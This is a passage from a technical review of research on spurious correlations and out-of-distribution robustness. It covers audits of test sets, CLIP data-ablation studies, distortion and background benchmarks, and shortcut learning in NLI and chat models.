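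The coloured digits show why. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in every set, and the colour rule is right 85% of the time in training. Take a family of models that follow colour on a random share *q* of the images and shape on the rest, and let colour match the label in a share *c* of the test images. Their accuracies, in percent, are

in distribution: 75 + 10*q*

out of distribution: 75 + (*c* − 75)*q*

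These models lie exactly on a straight line with slope (*c* − 75)/10. If colour matches the label in 80% of the test images, the slope is 0.5, so models that rely more on colour are more accurate on both sets, even though colour is less reliable than it was in training. If colour matches in 10% of the test images, as in the original task, the slope is −6.5. Relying on colour lowers test accuracy only if *c* is below 75%. More generally, a shortcut hurts test accuracy only if the spurious feature becomes less reliable than the core feature that a model could have used instead.

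Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show the linear trend and only a few pass the audit. The coloured digits meet the definition by construction, as the calculation shows. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers were also concerned about spurious correlations in CivilComments, a real dataset. For future test sets, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change a correlation abruptly without anyone editing the data.

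If the DomainBed test sets are misspecified, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results are weaker evidence against special training methods than they seemed, because a model that ignored a shortcut would gain nothing on those test sets and might even score lower. This does not show that the methods work, since Group DRO also had little advantage on the shifts constructed by Jeon and colleagues, many of which included strong spurious correlations.

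Whether a test set is "misspecified" also depends on the purpose of the test. A positive trend shows that shortcuts help about as much on this test set as they did in training, or at least do not hurt more than they help, but it does not show that models avoid them. If a developer's future data will resemble the test set, the shortcuts will be mostly harmless there too, and choosing the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy remains sound. Stanford HAI quotes the researchers mainly on medical diagnosis and bias detection, where failure in a minority of cases can matter more than average performance.

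### Searching for the examples that reverse the trend

Averaging over a test set can also hide a harmful shift that affects only some of its examples. Suppose 80% of the photographs from a new camera location show animals in daylight and 20% show them in infrared at night. Three models, ordered from lowest to highest in-distribution accuracy, score 60%, 75% and 90% on the daylight images but 50%, 40% and 30% on the infrared ones. Their overall scores are 58%, 68% and 78%, which looks like an ordinary positive trend.

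Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built an algorithm called OODSelect to find such subsets without knowing in advance what the examples have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the same training data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
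2. Run every model on every example from the shifted source and record in a table which answers are right.
3. Choose a subset size *S*.
4. Search for the *S* examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy across the models.
5. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the fourth step gives each example an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, then adjusts the weights to minimize

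correlation + *λ*(*S* − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. The correlation uses accuracies on the probit scale and ranges from −1 to 1. Salaudeen and colleagues treat values between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers for images and from BERT to GPT-2 for text.

The most striking result came from chest X-rays, which the models had to check for any abnormality. The models learned from four collections, and the shifted images came from a fifth, recorded at a single institution. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 shifted images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). In the appendix, the figure for that subset is −0.46, but the reversal is much stronger on a slightly smaller subset of 50,000.

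The table below gives one large subset for each dataset, with numbers from the appendix. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models cannot dominate it.

| Shifted test data | Total examples | Correlation on all | Subset size | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| CivilComments, one split | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
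| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 30,000 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| VLCS (objects, from four collections) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under rank correlation, which is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments but less true for the other datasets. The rank correlation on the 1,000 camera-trap images falls within the range they call weak, although it reaches −0.54 on a subset of 1,500. The rank correlation is positive at the second Camelyon17 hospital and on PACS, so the reversal there may come from a few models with extreme scores. Even the standard correlation on PACS barely reaches the threshold, and it does so on only 6%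 of the images.

The CivilComments result also complicates the earlier audit. On this split, the full set shows one of the strongest positive trends in the table, so whether a dataset exposes spurious correlations can depend on how researchers split it and which accuracy they report.

### Whether any search would find a reversal

An algorithm that searches for examples on which better models fail will probably find some. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks to show that their subsets are more than a by-product of the search.

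The most important check is testing on held-out models. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final correlation. If the search had only exploited chance errors of particular models, the reversal should have disappeared with new ones. They also split the models by type, so that ResNet models, for example, appeared on only one side. The correlations changed in strength, but the chest X-rays still showed a reversal.

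Random subsets kept the positive trend. For subsets of 5,000 or more chest X-rays, the average correlation stayed between 0.83 and 0.86, close to that of the full set, so a small sample alone does not reverse the trend. The images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, often gave positive correlations too. Subsets of different sizes, each found by a separate search, overlapped more than arbitrary selections would.

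The comparison with the most misclassified examples, meant to show that OODSelect does not simply collect difficult or mislabelled images, is less convincing. In small subsets, the correlation on the most misclassified examples was usually 0.00, probably because almost every model got almost all of them wrong, leaving nothing to correlate. In larger subsets of chest X-rays, it became clearly negative, at −0.44 for 7,500 images, though OODSelect reached −0.98 at that size. Difficulty is related to the reversal but does not explain it alone.

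Testing on held-out models does not rule out wrong labels as a cause. If somebody has labelled a bobcat as a coyote, accurate models will answer "bobcat" and be marked wrong, while weak models will sometimes answer "coyote" by mistake and be marked right. The same would happen with held-out models, so the search could collect mislabelled images and still pass the check.

Another experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, on the selected subsets. Across these models, accuracy on the subsets correlated positively with in-distribution accuracy, at 0.84 or more on the camera traps, Camelyon17 and the chest X-rays. If the images were simply mislabelled, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what models learn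 from the particular training sources. They could be learning a visual shortcut, but they could also be learning a source's labelling conventions, since the X-ray collections followed different annotation guidelines. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that vision-language models are robust, because these models may have been trained on the public datasets, or both sets may be equally far from their training data.

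A correlation also does not show how much accuracy a model loses. The trend is positive across the full set of chest X-rays but negative on a subset containing 77% of them, so accuracy on the other 16,433 images must rise more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset's 55,000 falls. A better model that gained ten points on the smaller part and lost one point on the larger part would still gain about 1.5 points overall. The reported correlation would be equally compatible with this small loss and with a much larger one.

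Finally, the cause of the failures remains mostly unknown. In Salaudeen and colleagues' camera-trap example, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones show centred bobcats in daylight. The selected chest X-rays differ from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, among other attributes. These differences are statistically significant, but even small differences can be significant in such a large collection. For datasets without records of such attributes, the researchers had language models suggest descriptions, with poor results. For PACS, where the test images are sketches, one suggestion was "extreme weather conditions".

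Two further experiments would strengthen the case. The first is to run the same search on ordinary held-out data, with no shift. A reversal of similar size there would mean the subsets reveal little about shift. Salaudeen and colleagues report no such run. The second is to choose a recorded attribute in advance, such as infrared lighting, and check whether the trend reverses on new images that have it.

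### What defenders of the trend can answer

The researchers who established the linear trend appear not to have published a reply to the two 2025 papers. Much of the criticism is compatible with their earlier work. Miller and colleagues reported that the trend fails on Camelyon17, and their theory predicts a line only if the shift is unrelated to the features that the models learned. Salaudeen and colleagues reach a similar condition. The two sides therefore mostly agree on when a line should appear but disagree on whether the test sets that produce one are a fair sample of the shifts that matter.

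One possible answer, which Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, is that a correlation is not spurious if it still holds in the shifted data as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that it can still harm the people or cases for which it fails. For example, a stereotype about gender and occupation may hold in both training and test data because both reflect the same bias in society. A model that uses the stereotype would then score well on average while treating some people wrongly.

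This disagreement is partly about what robustness should mean. Effective robustness depends only on average accuracy over a shifted test set, and the linear trend is a sound baseline for it wherever the trend holds. Even then, the model with the highest average accuracy could also be the worst on a substantial part of the same test set. The results on chest X-rays and CivilComments are good evidence that this happens, but they do not yet show how much accuracy is lost.

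## Whether web-trained models generalize or have seen the test domains

Salaudeen and colleagues object that many shifted test sets are too mild to expose shortcuts. For models trained on web images, some of these test sets may not be shifted at all. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web. CLIP labels sketches far more accurately than an ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but we can't tell from that score alone whether CLIP is generalizing from photographs or has learned from other sketches.

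OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers train their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They can remove part of the collection, retrain and measure how much performance drops. Two studies did this and seem to disagree, although all five researchers on the first also worked on the second.

### Removing the closest matches

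In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined whether CLIP does well because LAION contains images very similar to the test images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

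The researchers started from a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images to it. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP features. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

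| Images removed before training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The linear trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14% accuracy on the sketches for a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the closest matches therefore reduced effective robustness from about 36 points to 31, leaving roughly 85% of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar training images cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage. Sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data, so they did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unseen style.

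### Removing whole styles

The second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the styles themselves from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images are photographs and other pictures with fine surface texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the images classified with very high confidence, which gave one collection of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images of the wrong kind.

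They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and averaged their accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images was the most accurate on natural images, so its low score on renditions is not due to being weaker in general. Replacing 13 million natural images with clear renditions, as in the second row, was enough to restore the accuracy. This mixture matters because the random sample also contained many ambiguous images, and their absence might have caused the loss instead. In further comparisons with 4 to 57 million training images, models trained on natural images were about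 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on random samples. The ratio hardly changed with the number of training images, so the researchers expect the same result for larger collections.

Some images of the wrong kind must have got through the filter, since its precision on the validation images was 98%. At that rate, about a million of the 57 million images would be errors. Any renditions among them would have helped the model trained on natural images, so perfect filtering would probably have lowered that model's score further.

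The loss was limited to renditions. On the photographs of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Exposure to renditions therefore does not explain CLIP's advantage on these datasets. But photographs are a familiar style for these models, and Shi and colleagues' objection that a model trained on other data needs a different baseline still applies.

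### How both results can hold

The two studies deleted different images. The researchers ran their new classifier on the training set left after the 2023 deletions and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of LAION before the deletions. By these counts, the first study removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the classifier could identify with confidence. A model trained on what remained could still learn what sketches look like from sketches of chairs, and what dogs look like from photographs.

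The narrow 2023 conclusion that near-copies do not explain CLIP's scores therefore still holds. The 2024 result undermines the broader suggestion that CLIP learned to handle unseen styles from the size and variety of its web data, because models trained only on natural images fell to about the level of ImageNet networks on renditions.

The 2024 experiment removed all renditions at once, so it does not show whether CLIP needs sketches to recognize sketches or only needs enough images without realistic texture, such as paintings and clip art, to stop relying on texture. The second would be a real form of generalization, similar to what training on stylized images was meant to produce.

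### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated these possibilities by controlling which styles were in the training data and which classes appeared in each style. They trained CLIP models mostly on captioned ImageNet photographs and added images in up to five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The photographs in every training set covered all the classes. The test described below used sketches of one group of classes.

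| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Same, but with sketches only of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

The third row shows that CLIP can generalize to an unseen style. Adding the other four styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by 10.6 points, 43% of the difference between the first row and the last. The remaining gap shows that having seen sketches of the same classes still helps a great deal.

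More surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If the training sketches cover only certain classes, the model can learn that every sketch belongs to one of them, which is wrong for every test sketch. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This supports their explanation but may overstate the improvement, because the model may still have associated sketches with the classes it had seen, even though the test no longer let it choose them.

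Doodles were the clearest failure. In one setting, the model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes whose training images included doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Removing mentions of style, such as "doodle", from the captions did not help. Doodles shared fewer of the network's important neurons with other styles, which may be why what the model learned about a class from photographs did not carry over to them.

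Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 result came from recombining familiar styles and classes, though they call for further analysis to rule out other causes. Their own training sets had roughly half a million to ten million images, far fewer than LAION. Their results were consistent across three base collections and several network designs, but they did not test this kind of recombination at web scale.

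### Distortions that are rare on the web

A researcher can also leave the training data alone and build test images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, took this approach because blur, noise and compression, the usual synthetic corruptions, are common in web images. They designed six stranger distortions:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small photographs with matching colours.
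- Glitched moves parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with coloured figures.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that the distortions in LAION-C are less familiar to web-trained models than older corruptions are. They could easily find web images resembling the older corruptions. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is also further from LAION, at about 70 compared with 40 for the older corruptions. Finally, models perform worse on LAION-C. The third reason is weak because images can be hard without being unfamiliar. The second is also open to question because the distance is based on CLIP's own features.

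Nineteen people each classified 600 distorted images into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the best individual scores below come from several people. The two EVA models, large networks pretrained on tens of millions of images, had the highest overall scores in the comparison.

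| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA-02-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
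| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 19.9% |

The best people were more accurate than both EVA models on mosaics and slightly more accurate on glitched images. People also beat every model on vertical lines at the strongest level. The models' overall advantage came mostly from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal chat models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images, close to the best people's scores.

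These scores are good evidence that large models can cope with distortions they have probably never seen, but not that they do so by recognizing the object. At the higher levels, the stickers hide almost the whole object, and Li and colleagues think that some models use the background still visible. This shortcut works here because the distortions leave each object in its original scene. People and models also made different mistakes. On a scale where 1 means two observers fail on the same images and 0 means no more agreement than chance, people and models scored between 0.15 and 0.45.

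An image type that is rare on the web can also be familiar from training. The EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help with covered objects. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2-L trained in a similar way and scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

The results also don't show that training on web images by itself makes a model more robust to unfamiliar distortions than its accuracy on ordinary images would suggest. Three of the models score between 85.4% and 85.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On LAION-C, the one that started as a CLIP model trained on LAION scored 36.4%, compared with 47.1% for one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and 42.2% for a BEiT-v2 model. The comparison is small, and it is imperfect because the CLIP model divides images into coarser patches and may have lost some robustness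 when it was fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Styles and distortions change how the whole image looks, but a spurious correlation can fail even in an ordinary photograph, and more web images may not help if most of them contain the same correlation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that existing test sets are a poor check for this because their makers usually chose images that expose weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal to expose weaknesses of CLIP. It divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal, taken from the wildlife-recording app iNaturalist, into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, gives polar bears on grass as an example of an uncommon background.

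CLIP models did clearly worse on the uncommon backgrounds, though the size of the drop depends on the model. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a drop of more than five points for every CLIP model from the original study. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that the error of a medium-sized CLIP model rose from 32.1% to 46.6%. Wang and colleagues report that the spurious features had only limited influence on ImageNet models. On the dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they make the stronger claim that the ImageNet models are more robust.

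The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models is unfair because CLIP's own accuracy helped decide which images went into which group, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Suppose that CLIP and an ImageNet model are equally sensitive to backgrounds. An unusual background lowers each model's accuracy by 15 points on half of the animals and raises it by 5 on the other half, but the two models' halves are unrelated. Each model loses 5 points on average. If a researcher keeps only the animals on which CLIP loses accuracy, CLIP's average drop becomes 15 points while the ImageNet model's remains 5, so the ImageNet model looks three times as robust even though the two are equally sensitive.

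ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because its images were selected using a ResNet-50's errors, so neither test set can show which kind of model is more robust in general. However, CLIP models with different designs and training data all lost accuracy on CounterAnimal, which shows that CLIP has systematic weaknesses.

The cause of those losses is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues hid groups of similar image patches from CLIP and measured how much its answer depended on each group, then checked whether the important patches lay on the animal or the background. They attributed to the background 6.23% of the errors on images with common backgrounds and 7.26% of the errors on images with uncommon ones. Errors attributed to the background therefore rose from about 2.0% to 3.4% of all images, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the total rise in errors. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals,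 such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The two groups of photographs also differed in pose and viewpoint.

This method may underestimate the effect of the background, because it assigns each error to either the animal or the background. An unusual background could change a close decision between jaguar and cheetah even if CLIP relied mostly on the animal. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reached a similar conclusion by isolating the object instead. For some CLIP models, the drop of six or ten points stayed nearly the same when the object was isolated, so background cues alone cannot explain the drop.

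In a controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It fell by more than 50 points for some classes and hardly at all for others. The researchers did not choose the images based on CLIP's errors, but editing can damage an object or leave visible traces, so the background may not account for the whole drop.

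### Spurious correlations and scale

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models and more training data reduce reliance on known spurious features in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, a large zero-shot CLIP model averaged 92.0% accuracy but scored only 59.4% on its worst group. The gap did not shrink in larger CLIP models, and telling the model to ignore the background raised the worst-group score by only two points. On CelebA the gap was only 3.4 points, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

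CLIP could identify the background itself with 90.6% accuracy even in the worst group. Setlur and colleagues explain this contrast with a simple model of contrastive training. An image has a core feature *r*, which indicates the bird but is noisy, and a spurious feature *c*, which indicates the background clearly. Each is positive for water and negative for land. Because waterbirds usually appear near water, the captions "waterbird" and "water background" go with almost the same images, and the text network learns the same features for both. The zero-shot score for either caption is then

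score = *a* × *r* + *b* × *c*

and training makes *b* large relative to *a* when the bird is hard to recognize. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1, a landbird on water has an average score of −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so the model calls it a waterbird. More data of the same kind would not help, because the correlation is in the data.

The theory covers only linear networks and a simplified set of captions. It predicts below-chance accuracy in the worst group, whereas CLIP scored somewhat above chance. But it correctly predicts that CLIP will recognize the background much more reliably than the bird when the two conflict.

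CLIP's features still contained the information needed to identify the birds. A new last layer trained on them with Group DRO reached 93.2% accuracy on the worst group. Setlur and colleagues also trained a layer this way using background labels from CLIP instead of humans, and it reached 91.1%. The worst-group accuracy of retrained classifiers rose with model size, so scale improved what the networks could recognize, but it did not change which feature the zero-shot classifier used.

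Other evidence is more favourable to scale. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and better training data reduced the effect of the spurious features in CounterAnimal. If a particular CLIP model was used to choose the images, though, other CLIP models would tend to lose less accuracy for that reason alone. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP separates images of a class from images that contain only its spurious features. Larger CLIP models did this better, and CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers. These results do not directly contradict those of Setlur and colleagues, since a model can get better at rejecting an image with no bird in it and still mistake a landbird on water for a waterbird. They do mean that the lack of improvement on Waterbirds should not be generalized to every spurious correlation.

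### An experiment that could settle the dispute

For styles, the most informative experiment would combine the scale of the 2024 study with the control of the 2025 one. Researchers would train three CLIP models on the same number of web images, with photographs of every test class in each training set. The first set would include every style, the second every style except sketches, and the third only photographs. If the second model recognized sketches almost as well as the first, CLIP would be generalizing to an unseen style. If it did no better than the third, CLIP's success on sketches would depend on having been trained on them.

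The small-scale results suggest an outcome in between, and the experiment would show whether more data moves the second model closer to the first. It would have to be repeated with other styles left out in turn, because the failure on doodles shows that the outcome can vary by style. Kempf and colleagues propose filtering LAION by style, but did not have the computing power to train on the filtered data.

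To settle the question for spurious correlations, researchers would instead have to remove chosen combinations of animal and background from the web data, such as polar bears on grass, while keeping other images of polar bears and of grass. They would then collect new photographs of the missing combinations, sort them by background before running any model, and test CLIP and ImageNet models on all of them. Trained people would also have to classify the same photographs, to distinguish errors caused by a misleading background from errors caused by an animal that is hard to see.

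## Whether current language models and agents still take shortcuts

Spurious correlations like those in CLIP's training images also occur in web text and in the datasets that researchers write for language models. The best-known early findings, from 2018 and 2019, concern models far smaller than today's. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find shortcuts in newer systems, including models that process images and agents that use tools, but most of the controlled experiments use small open models.

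### Labels that half the input gives away

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). To make the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed hired workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. Finding the label should require reading the premise, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it was right on 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). Always giving the most common label scores about 35%.

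The workers' writing habits explain the result. Many contradicted a premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never", or by writing that somebody was sleeping. They often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose the premise did not mention. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped an exact number. The example in the SNLI instructions, which turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", may have encouraged this last habit.

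Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the workers' habits. But a model that relied only on those habits, like the hypothesis-only classifier, would score close to zero on the hard questions, so the full models must often have used the premise as well. The hard questions may also be harder for other reasons.

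Deleting the easy questions from the training data would not solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in entailment and neutral examples and becomes a misleading cue for those classes.

### Word overlap taken for entailment

A model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis can still take a shortcut. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

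The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In half of them, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The four models tested on HANS included BERT, then one of the best language models, which scored 84.1% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four were almost always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it did not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

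People also find these sentences hard, but they make different errors. Hired workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate on both labels. BERT does well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for this task but did not use it. Networks trained on Waterbirds likewise underused what they had learned about the birds.

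McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MultiNLI training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS and lost no accuracy on the ordinary test. It did less well when they left some sentence types out of the added data. When all the added passive sentences were cases of non-entailment, BERT got every passive case of entailment wrong, evidently because it had replaced the overlap rule with a rule about passives.

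Researchers are still finding shortcuts in older models such as BERT and RoBERTa. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might predict the MultiNLI labels, each written as a small program that checks a text for the pattern. They kept ten patterns that did predict a label, then had a language model edit each pattern out of example texts without changing the meaning. Removing the pattern changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction for nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa's for six. RoBERTa, a slightly newer model with longer pretraining, did not use the contradiction cues that misled BERT. Retraining the last layer on data balanced with these programs raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

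This is some evidence that better pretraining removes particular shortcuts. But *UNMASK* trained only BERT and RoBERTa, so it is not evidence about current frontier models. A high HANS score from a frontier model would also be hard to interpret, because the test has been public since 2019 and its sentences may be in the training data.

### Sentence pattern instead of meaning

Chat models learn to follow instructions from examples, and examples of the same kind of task often share a sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models learn to associate that structure with the topic. In their standard example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

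To test this under control, they trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, had a sentence pattern of its own. They then changed the words or used a pattern that belonged to a different kind of fact. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording of the prompt | Accuracy with the fact's own pattern | Accuracy with another fact's pattern |
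|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, while changing the pattern cut accuracy by more than half. Size did not help, since the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters also lost 40 to 50 points when the pattern changed.

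The effect may be less of an error than the experiment's design makes it look. Shaib and colleagues wrote all the sentences as vague statements that two things are related, so that no word would hint at the kind of fact. Either a country or a continent could fit the meaning of such a sentence, and the pattern was one of the few clues to which was correct. The experiment shows that models readily learn to connect a pattern with a kind of answer, but not that they follow the pattern when the words make the question clear.

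The researchers also tested finished models on real instruction data. The models classified the sentiment of tweets using two sets of instructions, both reworded with synonyms. One set counted as familiar for a tweet and the other did not. From the familiar set to the unfamiliar one, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2, from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was 33% with both.

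However, an instruction counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model confused by one instruction will probably also be confused by a close rewording of it, so some drop would appear even if the model had never connected a pattern with a subject. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on this data. They tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also report that unfamiliar sentence patterns can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

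### Misleading cues in pictures

Models that answer questions about pictures can be tested on a much wider range of shortcuts than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 shortcuts from the mistakes of GPT-4o, which had wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. GPT-4o then picked out the errors that a misleading cue could explain, and people checked them, which left 194 errors. In a typical case, a picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, and a model answers that it is raining.

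For each of these questions, they generated ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it. They kept a question if accuracy differed by at least 30 points between the two groups for at least one of three models. The final test, SpuriVerse, has the 124 original questions and 1,240 synthetic ones that contain the cue. These are the scores of six of the fifteen models, with a random sample of questions from the same sources for comparison:

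| Model | Original questions | Synthetic questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
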